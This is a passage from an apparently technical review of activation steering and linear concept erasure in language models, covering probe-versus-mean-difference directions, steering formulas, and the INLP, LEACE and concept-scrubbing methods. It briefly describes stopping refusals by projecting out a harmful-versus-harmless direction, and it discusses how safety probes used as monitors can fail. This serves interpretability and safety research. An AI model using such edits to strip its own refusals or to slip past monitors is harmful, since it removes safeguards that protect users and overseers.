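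A probe may steer better if it detects what the model is about to do rather than what the question is about. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei trained a probe to predict whether a model would decline a question or answer it wrongly. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the activations once along the probe's direction just before the reply made 97 per cent of the wrong answers open like a refusal, up from 10 per cent. Only 30 per cent became actual refusals, because the model often wrote "As of 2024..." and then gave an answer. Writing the opening words for the model, without changing its activations, had about the same result. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply starts, and those opening words influence the rest.

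Kazei also compared several ways of finding the direction. The most effective directions were derived from the model's output, either by using a feature that promotes refusal openings or by directly maximising their probability. A probe had the least effect, although it was as accurate as any of the others. In this comparison, a direction's effect depended on how directly it acted on the next token, and accuracy was a poor predictor of it.

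### Three factors behind a small push

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula for how much a small push changes the chance that a model expresses a concept. They represent the concept by a set of tokens, which for refusal might include "cannot" and "won't".

Let zᵢ be the logit of token i. The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits by approximately

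u = Jv,

where J is a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. All the computation between the push and the output is contained in J. Differentiating the softmax then gives the change in each probability:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(uᵢ − ū), where ū = Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ.

The average ū gives more weight to likely tokens. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average.

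Now let rᵢ be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest, and let P be the total probability of the concept's tokens. Adding up their changes gives

ΔP ≈ Σᵢ rᵢpᵢ(uᵢ − ū) = Cov(r, u),

the covariance between belonging to the concept and gaining from the push, again weighted by probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ σ(u) × σ(r) × Corr(r, u).

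The first factor, **capacity**, is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. If it raises every logit by 5, the probabilities stay the same and the capacity is zero. The second factor, **responsiveness**, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's probability. It is largest when P is one half and close to zero when P is near 0 or 1. It depends on the context, not on the direction. The third factor, **alignment**, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over the others.

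### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model is about to answer a question about an invented country, and its next token will be "Unfortunately" with probability 0.2, "The" with 0.5, or "In" with 0.3. Only "Unfortunately" expresses the concept of admitting ignorance, so the responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.

A push changes the three logits by 1, −1 and 1. The weighted average change is 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0, and each change differs from it by 1, so the capacity is 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the alignment is 0.2/(1 × 0.4) = 0.5. Multiplying the factors gives 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 per unit of push. For a push a tenth as strong, the formula predicts a rise in the probability of "Unfortunately" from 0.2 to 0.22, and the exact softmax gives 0.2199.

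The same vector can do much less, or the opposite, in another context:

| Context | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The logits change by only 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| The probabilities are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.49 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The logits change by 1, 3 and 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

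In the last row, the push raises the logit of "Unfortunately" but makes the word less likely, because it raises the logit of "The" more. In the third row, alignment falls along with responsiveness, because "In" now gets nearly all of the gain. The factors have separate definitions, but one change of context can affect more than one of them.

Low responsiveness may be part of the problem with Norlandia. Galeone and colleagues found that in the last layer the model gave about 99 per cent of the probability to a token that begins copying the country's name. That left at most 1 per cent for all the words that admit ignorance, which limits their responsiveness at that point to about 0.1.

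### Measuring the factors in real models

Shafran and Geva measured the three factors, capacity, responsiveness and alignment, for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They steered with mean differences on 16,000 passages of ordinary text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 per cent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 per cent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed it. Steering had almost no effect when all three factors were low.

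Part of this result follows from the algebra, because a product is small whenever one of its factors is. The formula is exact only for tiny pushes, but the experiment shows that it still works well for real ones. The experiment also shows that the problem is common, since exactly one factor was low in 26 to 31 per cent of the cases compared.

They illustrate alignment with the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They estimated the effect of adding a direction for "green" at different tokens. At the last token, the later computation was very sensitive to changes, but the direction's alignment was only 0.14. At the earlier word "green", its alignment was 0.88, and the predicted effect on the answer was 3.2 times as large. The direction was the same at both tokens, so only the context and the remaining computation differed.

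No fixed direction is likely to be the best in every context. When the best direction for a concept in one context was used in another, it kept less than a tenth of the achievable alignment in early layers and at most 40 per cent in later ones. A mean-difference direction can still work across many contexts, but it will be a compromise between them.

Responsiveness could explain a result that Sadeghi and Becker obtained with PopQA, a set of factual questions. They steered three models towards saying that they didn't know. When a model's wrong answer was one it was unsure of and rarely repeated if asked again, steering raised the share of "don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. When the model was confident and kept repeating its wrong answer, the rise was only 2 to 5 points, although these are probably the errors that a user would find hardest to notice. Sadeghi and Becker didn't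 measure responsiveness, but a confident model is presumably much less likely to say that it doesn't know to begin with.

### Probes restricted to directions that matter

The capacity measurements may explain why an accurate probe can steer a model poorly. In any one context, a model's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions. A probe gains accuracy from any direction that helps separate the classes, including directions in the other 99 per cent. Shafran and Geva found that mean differences had 26 per cent more capacity than ordinary probes.

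This agrees with a result from Sadeghi and Becker, who compared directions ranging from noise-cancelling detectors to the plain mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were either among the best detectors or closer than them to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The later layers do not necessarily respond to the parts of the activation that a probe uses to cancel noise.

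To test this explanation, Shafran and Geva trained what they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they found the 128 directions to which the model's output was most sensitive on average. They then trained a probe in the usual way, but allowed it to use only those directions. Its score for steering, which combines how clearly the text expresses the concept with how fluent it is, improved on that of an ordinary probe in all four models:

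| Model | Median improvement in steering |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 118% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% |

Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. So most of what the ordinary probes could detect was also detectable in directions that affect the output, and removing the rest made the probes better at steering. But causal probes often did no better than the mean difference, which takes far less computation. Causal probes are mainly useful as evidence that low capacity is one reason for the gap between detecting and steering.

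The formula can also help choose which tokens to steer. Shafran and Geva steered only a quarter of the tokens in the text. Steering the tokens with the largest predicted effect scored better than steering randomly chosen ones in 19 of 20 settings, by 44 per cent on average.

### Trying to correct false answers

Making a model give a correct answer is harder than making it say it doesn't know. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong answers in seven models with 117 million to seven billion parameters. They asked 500 trivia questions, found the direction that separated right from wrong answers, and added or subtracted it at three strengths. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model, sign and strength.

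The result is weaker than that figure makes it seem. The detectors weren't good, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five larger models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better. Roy and colleagues also intervened only once, at a single token and layer. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction was merely correlated with errors or the intervention was badly calibrated.

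A correction rate of exactly zero is a little suspicious. It was zero even when the models chose words partly at random, where simply asking again should fix a few errors by luck. The paper reports no behaviour that the same procedure did change, so the steering may have had hardly any effect.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a better-controlled test on medical exam questions. Liu focused on questions that Llama-3.1-8B clearly could answer, because it was right in at least 60 per cent of attempts, but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe could partly distinguish these failures from other wrong answers. Its accuracy was 71.6 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The same code did change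 refusals, so a broken implementation can't explain the lack of improvement.

Liu attributes this to heavy overlap between the failure direction and directions the model needs to answer at all. About 88 per cent of the failure direction was common to every kind of wrong answer, and steering along that common part reduced accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The probe's confidence on a question was also uncorrelated with whether steering helped on that question (correlation −0.002).

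The reason is probably simpler for many trivia questions. A model can always write "I don't know", but it can give the right name only if it has stored that name. A fixed vector doesn't contain the separate answers to hundreds of questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes the same argument after finding that pushing along a direction for correctness didn't supply missing facts. This explanation doesn't apply to Liu's questions, which the model usually got right.

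### When the probe may be too weak

Some of these failures may come from poor detectors. If so, accuracy matters more than it has seemed to so far. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports removing a direction for capitulation, or flipping an answer, from each of three models. Removing the directions with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the first was clearly better than chance. Removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions from different models can't establish a threshold, but they are a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from a weak probe.

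Higher accuracy doesn't reliably help, though. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied whether models admit in their written reasoning that they used a hint in the question. Across four kinds of hint, a probe's AUROC was unrelated to how well steering worked in any model, but four kinds are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The nearly perfect detectors that increased invented answers are stronger evidence, because greater accuracy could not have fixed them.

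Steering along a direction may also change one output but not another. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that tracks whether a gain or loss is still on paper or has been realised, for example by selling an investment. People take different risks in the two situations. The direction also tracked this distinction on new prompts, but steering along it either way had no detectable effect on the model's typical bet. When they asked the model to classify the situation instead, steering one way raised the share it called realised from 14 to 20 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 12 per cent. They treat this second test as only diagnostic because some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake, but it suggests that the direction slightly influenced how the model classified the situation.

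### Choosing a safety probe for accuracy

Whether a direction changes behaviour depends on the context and on what the later layers do with it, and a probe's accuracy measures neither. A developer who picks a safety probe only for accuracy can't assume that adding its direction will make the model safer. Adding it might do nothing or make the behaviour worse, as the mean difference did for invented answers. Even if the direction works in a test on plainly worded harmful requests, it could fail on requests written as code, because its alignment could be low there.

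A probe that can't steer may still be a good monitor. Roy and colleagues point out that their probe can flag a likely error before the model has written anything, which a measure based on the finished answer can't do. Making a monitor steerable can also reduce its accuracy. If the 3.4-point loss of accuracy in causal probes fell equally on harmful and harmless requests, an operator would get 34 more false alarms for every 1,000 harmless requests. Most operators would do better to use one vector for monitoring and another for steering.

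## Removing a concept from the reach of linear probes

Projecting out a probe's direction makes that probe useless, but a new probe trained on the altered activations can often find the concept again. Concept erasure aims to prevent any linear probe from detecting the concept. According to the theory behind it, an edit must remove the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, rather than the direction given by the best probe's weights.

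### Fair classifiers and amnesic models

Researchers first wanted to erase concepts to make software fairer. Software that screens job applications might use word embeddings, which carry information about gender even when nobody has labelled it. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing a few gender directions, computed from pairs of words such as "he" and "she". Gonen and Goldberg later showed that this mostly hid the bias, since much of the gender information remained in the embeddings.

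In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced a second use, called amnesic probing. They erased a concept, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations and checked whether the model got worse at predicting words. If it did, and erasing the same number of random directions did less harm, the model had probably been using the concept. The method tests whether the concept is necessary for the model's predictions, and it is reliable only if the erasure removes the concept and very little else.

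### Projecting out one probe after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) aims for linear guarding, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept more accurately than by always guessing the most common label. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and projects the classifier's weight vector out of the representations. It then repeats both steps on the altered representations until new classifiers do no better than guessing.

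A two-number example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common, with average activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both numbers follow a bell curve with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The mean difference is Δμ = (2, 0), but the best probe points along Σ⁻¹Δμ, which is proportional to (1, −0.8). Its score, x₁ − 0.8x₂, averages 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, with a variance of

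1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.64 = 0.36

within each class. The standard deviation is 0.6, so each average is 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold at zero, and the probe is about 95 per cent accurate.

Projecting out the probe's direction moves the class averages to (0.39, 0.49) and (−0.39, −0.49), which are closer together but still different. A new probe that uses the score 0.8x₁ + x₂ is about 68 per cent accurate, because the score averages 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other, with a variance of 2.92. A second round of INLP would stop this probe from working too, but it would also turn every activation into (0, 0), because the example has only two dimensions.

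The amount that one round of projection leaves behind depends on the angle between the probe and the mean difference, whose cosine is 0.78 in the example. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports cosines, averaged over layers, of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model. By the formula for near misses, projecting out the probe would leave 2 to 4 per cent of the component along the mean difference for compassion and 36 per cent for honesty. The example is not an unusually bad case, since its cosine is close to the one for honesty.

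Real activations have far more than two dimensions, so INLP can run for many rounds without destroying all the information in them. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on embeddings of words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100 per cent to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds. The learned directions also worked better than hand-picked ones. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4 per cent, whereas removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7 per cent.

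### Why one projection can be enough

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead proposed mean projection, which projects out the difference between the class averages. In the example, this turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). Because x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, no probe of any kind can do better than 50 per cent.

As a detector, x₁ alone is 84 per cent accurate, compared with 95 per cent for the best probe, but the best probe's direction is a worse one to remove. The probe is more accurate because it uses x₂ to cancel noise in x₁. Projecting out its direction therefore removes a mixture of x₁ and x₂ and leaves part of the class difference in place.

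Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that one mean projection hid gender in the word embeddings from linear classifiers, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. INLP also brought the similarities between word vectors closer to human judgements, raising the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection left it at 0.373. But adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same improvement, so the improvement did not come from removing gender.

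Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals by projecting out the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. This edit is a mean projection, so it kept linear probes from distinguishing the two kinds of request at the layer and token used to compute the means, at least for requests like those in their dataset.

### Equal averages defeat every linear predictor

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines linear guardedness more precisely. A linear predictor gives each activation x the score b + wᵀx, and a loss function measures how bad that score is for an example with label z. The definition covers every loss that is convex in the score (its graph never curves downwards), such as cross-entropy. The activations linearly guard the concept if, for every such loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant score. *LEACE*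 proves that this holds exactly when all the classes have the same average activation, which is why mean projection works.

To see that equal averages are enough, take any linear predictor and look at one class at a time. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. For example, if two harmful requests get scores of 2 and 0, their cross-entropy losses are 0.13 and 0.69, which average 0.41. If both requests got the average score of 1, the loss would be only 0.31. So within each class,

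average loss ≥ loss at the score b + wᵀμ_z,

where μ_z is the average activation in class z. If every class has the same average μ, the right-hand side uses the same score, b + wᵀμ, for every class. That is a constant predictor. The linear predictor therefore can't have a lower average loss than some constant, so it can't beat the best constant either.

For the other direction, suppose the averages differ. Start from the best constant predictor for cross-entropy, which gives every activation a probability p of belonging to class 1, where p is that class's share of the data. Its weights w are all zero. The rate at which the average loss changes as w moves away from zero is

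−p(1 − p)Δμ.

If Δμ isn't zero, moving w slightly towards Δμ gives a linear predictor with a lower loss than the constant. In the example, p = 0.5 and Δμ = (2, 0), so the rate is (−0.5, 0), and raising the weight on x₁ slightly from zero reduces the loss. The constant can therefore be the best linear predictor only if the averages are equal.

EleutherAI's *oracle leace* proves that p(1 − p)Δμ is also the covariance between the activation and the label. So a concept with two classes is linearly guarded exactly when the label has zero covariance with every number in the activation. A linear edit, which replaces x with Ax + c for some fixed matrix A and vector c, therefore guards the concept exactly when AΔμ = 0. This means that all successful linear edits delete the mean difference and differ only in what else they do to the activation.

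The theorem is about loss, but Ravfogel and colleagues defined guarding in terms of accuracy, and a concept that is guarded under the first measure may not be under the second. Suppose the representation is a single number that is 1 for three-quarters of harmful requests and −3 for the rest, and −1 for three-quarters of harmless requests and 3 for the rest. Both classes average zero, so no linear predictor beats a constant on any convex loss. But a rule that flags every positive number is right 75 per cent of the time. Its mistakes all fall on the larger values, where a convex loss penalizes them heavily, while accuracy counts every mistake equally.

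Haghighatkhah and colleagues recognised that outliers could weaken mean projection in this way. They proposed using a multidimensional median instead and proved that the number of misclassifications is close to the best possible in the worst case. But the median takes so much computation for long vectors that they recommend the mean in practice.

### LEACE and the smallest edit

Mean projection guards the concept but changes activations more than it needs to. In the example it sets x₁ to zero, even though x₂ contains information about x₁ that has nothing to do with harm. Belrose and colleagues looked for the linear edit that guards the concept with the smallest average squared change to the activations. They call their solution least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

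r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P is the projection onto the whitened mean difference, WΔμ. When there are more than two classes, P projects onto the space spanned by several such differences.

The covariance that W removes is that of the whole dataset. In the example, x₁ has a total variance of 2, of which 1 comes from variation within the classes and 1 from the difference between them. The variance of x₂ is 1 and the covariance is 0.8. For the activation (2, 1), the steps are as follows:

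1. Whitening turns (2, 1) into about (1.31, 0.58) and makes the mean difference point along (0.94, −0.35).
2. Projecting onto that direction gives (0.97, −0.36), the part of the whitened activation that LEACE will remove.
3. Reversing the whitening turns this part into (1.2, 0).
4. Subtracting it from the original activation leaves (0.8, 1).

LEACE turns each point (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂), replacing x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂. Since x₂ averages zero in both classes, so does the prediction, and linear probes still cannot detect the concept. The table compares the edits, including one that uses the labels.

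| Edit | Activation after the edit | Accuracy of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | on the line through (0.8, 1) | 68% | 0.83 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 50% | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 50% | 1.36 |
| LEACE with known labels | (x₁ − 1, x₂) if harmful, (x₁ + 1, x₂) if harmless | 50% | 1 |

The last edit, which EleutherAI derives in *oracle leace*, shifts the two classes so that they have the same average. It makes the smallest change of any edit in the table that reduces a new probe to guessing, but it needs the correct label of every activation it edits. It can also leave traces of the label that a non-linear network could learn to use, so EleutherAI advises against training deep networks on the edited activations.

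In the example, mean projection and LEACE would be the same edit if x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated within the classes. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that projecting out a mean difference of length one is the same as LEACE when the activations average zero, vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. Real activations don't usually meet these conditions, so projecting out the mean difference normally does some avoidable damage.

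### Where the probe and the mean difference appear in the formula

For a concept with two classes, LEACE has a simpler form:

r(x) = x − Δμ · wᵀ(x − μ)/(wᵀΔμ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

In this formula, w has the same direction whether Σ is the covariance of the whole dataset or the covariance within the classes, and that is also the direction of the best linear probe. LEACE subtracts a multiple of the mean difference from each activation, and the probe determines the multiple. In the example, wᵀx is proportional to x₁ − 0.8x₂, the score of the 95 per cent accurate probe, and LEACE subtracts (x₁ − 0.8x₂, 0).

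This is a clear mathematical case of detection and editing calling for different vectors. The two are closely related, since each can be computed from the other. Sadeghi and Becker point out that multiplying the best probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a vector along the mean difference, following the work of Haufe and colleagues. In the example, the probe (1, −0.8) becomes

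(2 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (1.36, 0).

A researcher can therefore recover an editing direction from a probe's weights and enough activations to estimate the covariance. The result is exact for the best linear probe in this setting and approximate for probes trained in other ways.

### Limits of the guarantee

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicts people's professions from the activations that BERT, an early Google language model, produces for their short biographies. Erasing gender reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier to chance, but lowered accuracy on profession only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But after they retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158, although a linear classifier still could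 not predict gender from those activations better than chance.

One likely reason is that linear guardedness depends on averages over a whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender can be linearly guarded across a dataset while a classifier can still predict it within a subgroup such as nurses. Similarly, an edit could make the averages for harmful and harmless requests equal overall but leave them different for requests about chemistry.

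The guarantee is also limited to the data used to compute the averages, because new data will have slightly different averages. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this on seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, in three language models. They fitted each eraser on 120 activations, trained a new probe on 40 others and tested it on another 40. Before erasure, the probes averaged 89.3 per cent accuracy, with both classes counting equally, and removing one random direction had no effect. LEACE reduced accuracy to 66.3 per cent and removing 20 directions with INLP reduced it to 66.9 per cent, both well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

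Errors in the estimated means probably account for much of what remained, because there were only 120 examples and each activation contains thousands of numbers. Hiding a concept from probes on new inputs requires enough data to estimate its mean difference well, and the theorem assumes that such an estimate is available.

### Why the mean difference is a safer choice for steering

Erasure gives one reason to prefer the mean difference to a probe's weights. EleutherAI's *diff in means* gives another, which applies to steering. A researcher who steers a model usually has labels for a concept, such as harm, but doesn't know how the model reads that concept. The labels may be noisy, or the model may use a related concept of its own. The argument assumes that the model reads its concept with a linear score, βᵀx + α, and that the researcher knows only that this score predicts the labels better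 than a constant does.

Adding a small multiple of a unit vector u changes the model's score in proportion to βᵀu. A researcher who knew β would do best to push along it. Without knowing β, they can look for the u with the best worst-case effect over every β that satisfies the assumption. As noted earlier, any linear predictor that beats a constant has βᵀΔμ > 0, so pushing along Δμ always raises the score. Pushing in any other direction lowers the score for some possible β.

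In the two-number example, suppose the model scores harm using the weights β = (0.5, 1). These weights detect harm with only about 64 per cent accuracy, though that is better than guessing. Adding (1, 0), which points along the mean difference, raises the model's score by 0.5. Adding the best probe's weights, (1, −0.8), changes it by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Steering along this probe, which is 95 per cent accurate, would therefore make the model treat the request as less harmful.

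The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, since β could be almost perpendicular to Δμ and the push would then do very little. "Optimal" also refers only to the worst case. If the model reads the concept the same way as the best probe, steering along the probe's weights will have a larger effect than steering equally far along the mean difference.

Sadeghi and Becker's measurements mostly fit this picture. In the three models they tested, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the mean difference when both disturbed neutral text equally. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and directions between them did 27 to 56 per cent better than the mean difference. That advantage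 shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

The theorem assumes a linear score, which is a strong assumption because the later layers are non-linear and may not use the concept at all. Even if the push raises the model's score for the concept, the theorem doesn't cover how that score affects the model's output. When Galeone and colleagues steered along a mean difference that perfectly separated invented places from real things, the model made up more answers. If the labels are confounded with something like formality, the guarantee applies equally to a model that uses formality instead of harm. The mean difference is therefore a better first candidate for control than a probe's weights, but it still needs a behavioural test.

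### Erasing a concept at one layer

Cleaner erasure changes the results of amnesic probing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated Elazar and colleagues' experiments on BERT with all three methods. One concept was the grammatical relation between words, such as subject or object, with 41 labels. The table shows how accurately the model predicted words after each erasure. Its accuracy before erasure was 94.1 per cent.

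| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasing grammatical relations | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

INLP made the model almost useless, but random projections did even more damage, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The other two methods do provide evidence, because they harmed the model much more than the corresponding random projections did, but they suggest a far smaller effect than INLP implied. The gap between 79.5 and 86.8 per cent may come from the extra disturbance that mean projection causes, although both methods left probes slightly more accurate than always guessing the most common relation.

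Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. Erasing it had little effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, even though previous research had found that probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers.

A small effect from erasing a concept at an early layer may also mean that the model recovered the concept afterwards. Erasing a concept once only guarantees that linear probes can't read it at the point of the edit, and a transformer can compute it again from other information in the activation or from other tokens. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out an object is in the sky, but after a single attention block a linear probe could read the measure nearly as well as before.

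### Concept scrubbing

To stop a model from rebuilding a concept in this way, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations at the next, so they compute the edits one layer at a time rather than all from the original model. They compute the edit for the first layer, apply it to the activations for the whole dataset, and run the altered activations through that layer. They then compute the second edit from the results, and continue to the last layer.

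LEACE can make activations longer, which a plain projection never does. In the two-number example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 1), increasing the length from 1 to 1.28. This growth can compound over many layers, and in some models the activations grew without limit. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with a plain projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. The blend still hides the concept from linear probes, because both edits remove the differences between the class means, and so does any weighted average of them.

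The paper tests scrubbing by removing information about part of speech from seven language models, four from EleutherAI's Pythia family and three from Meta's LLaMA family. It then measures how well each model predicts text, in bits per byte, where higher is worse. SAL is an earlier method that projects out the same mean differences without adjusting for correlations. With two classes, it is the same as mean projection. The last column shows the result for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

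| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
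| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech with LEACE made every model much worse, whereas removing the same number of random directions at every layer did almost nothing. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They also note that they would have overestimated this reliance if they had used only SAL.

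The same criticism may apply to LEACE in some of the Pythia models. After scrubbing, three of the four did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that, since it could still use those frequencies. More likely, scrubbing pushed these models into states that their later layers couldn't process properly. The LLaMA results are more convincing, because the scrubbed models still predicted text much better than the token-frequency predictor would.

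Part of speech is also a very broad concept that matters for nearly every word. Belrose and colleagues call for tests that scrub much narrower concepts and measure whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

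## What remains after a concept is erased

LEACE stops linear probes from detecting a concept, but it may leave a lot of information about the concept that non-linear methods can detect. "Erasure" can mean either removing a concept or hiding it. An edit *removes* a concept if the edited activations are statistically independent of it, so that no probe of any kind can recover information about it. If the edit only stops one class of probes, such as linear ones, from detecting the concept, and other methods still can, it *hides* the concept. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so the model may still use a concept that an edit has only hidden.

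### A pattern with equal averages

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and takes four values equally often. Harmful requests are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This pattern is called XOR (exclusive or) because a request is harmless when exactly one number is negative. Both classes average (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded before any edit. LEACE would leave every activation unchanged because the class means are already equal.

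A network with two hidden units can detect the concept perfectly. One unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) and the other computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their sum is |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one. The MLP in a transformer layer does calculations of this kind. It could write the sum back into the residual stream along some direction, and the model could use it to decide whether to refuse. A linear probe would then classify requests badly at one layer and perfectly at the next.

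Before the MLP, flagging requests with x₁ + x₂ > 1 catches half of the harmful ones and none of the harmless ones. This linear rule is 75 per cent accurate, even though no linear predictor beats a constant on a convex loss.

### Leaks through a classifier's answers

People often erase a concept and then train a classifier for another task on the edited representations. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies whether the classifier's predictions can still reveal the concept. For example, a company might erase gender from its representations of customer reviews, train a classifier to predict whether each review is positive, and find that the predictions still depend on gender.

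The paper considers log-linear models, which compute a linear score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with softmax. A representation guards a concept against these models if using the representation to predict the concept lowers their best achievable cross-entropy by less than a small amount ε.

When the task has two classes, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear classifier's answers also leak less than ε about the concept. Each answer depends only on which side of a boundary the representation falls. If someone could guess the concept well from the answer, a linear model could use the same boundary to read the concept directly from the representation.

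However, the proof covers only simplified models with two possible levels of confidence. Their loss depends only on their accuracy, so a concept is guarded against them when no linear rule is noticeably more accurate than always guessing the more common label. This condition is stricter than equal averages. The XOR pattern fails it because a linear rule gets 75 per cent of the labels right. A task classifier that answered "yes" only at (1, 1) would reveal that those requests were harmful. An edit like LEACE therefore isn't enough by itself to secure the two-class guarantee.

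With more classes, a classifier's answers can reveal the whole concept. In the XOR pattern, a task could have four classes, one for each corner. A softmax classifier could give the classes the weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1) the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so with α = 3 the classifier gives the correct corner a probability of 0.995. The corner determines whether the request is harmful, yet a log-linear model predicting harm from the same activations would do no better than one that ignored them.

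Such leakage can happen in a language model even though the output layer is linear, because the model picks the highest of thousands of token scores, and that step is not linear. Earlier work on erasure had assumed that the linear output layer ruled it out. The theorem requires data that fall into regions, each with only one value of the concept, so it shows that complete leakage is possible, not that it is common. The theorem might help explain why the retrained profession classifier in the LEACE experiment still treated men and women differently, since that classifier also picked from many options, in its case 28 professions.

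### Leaks within a group

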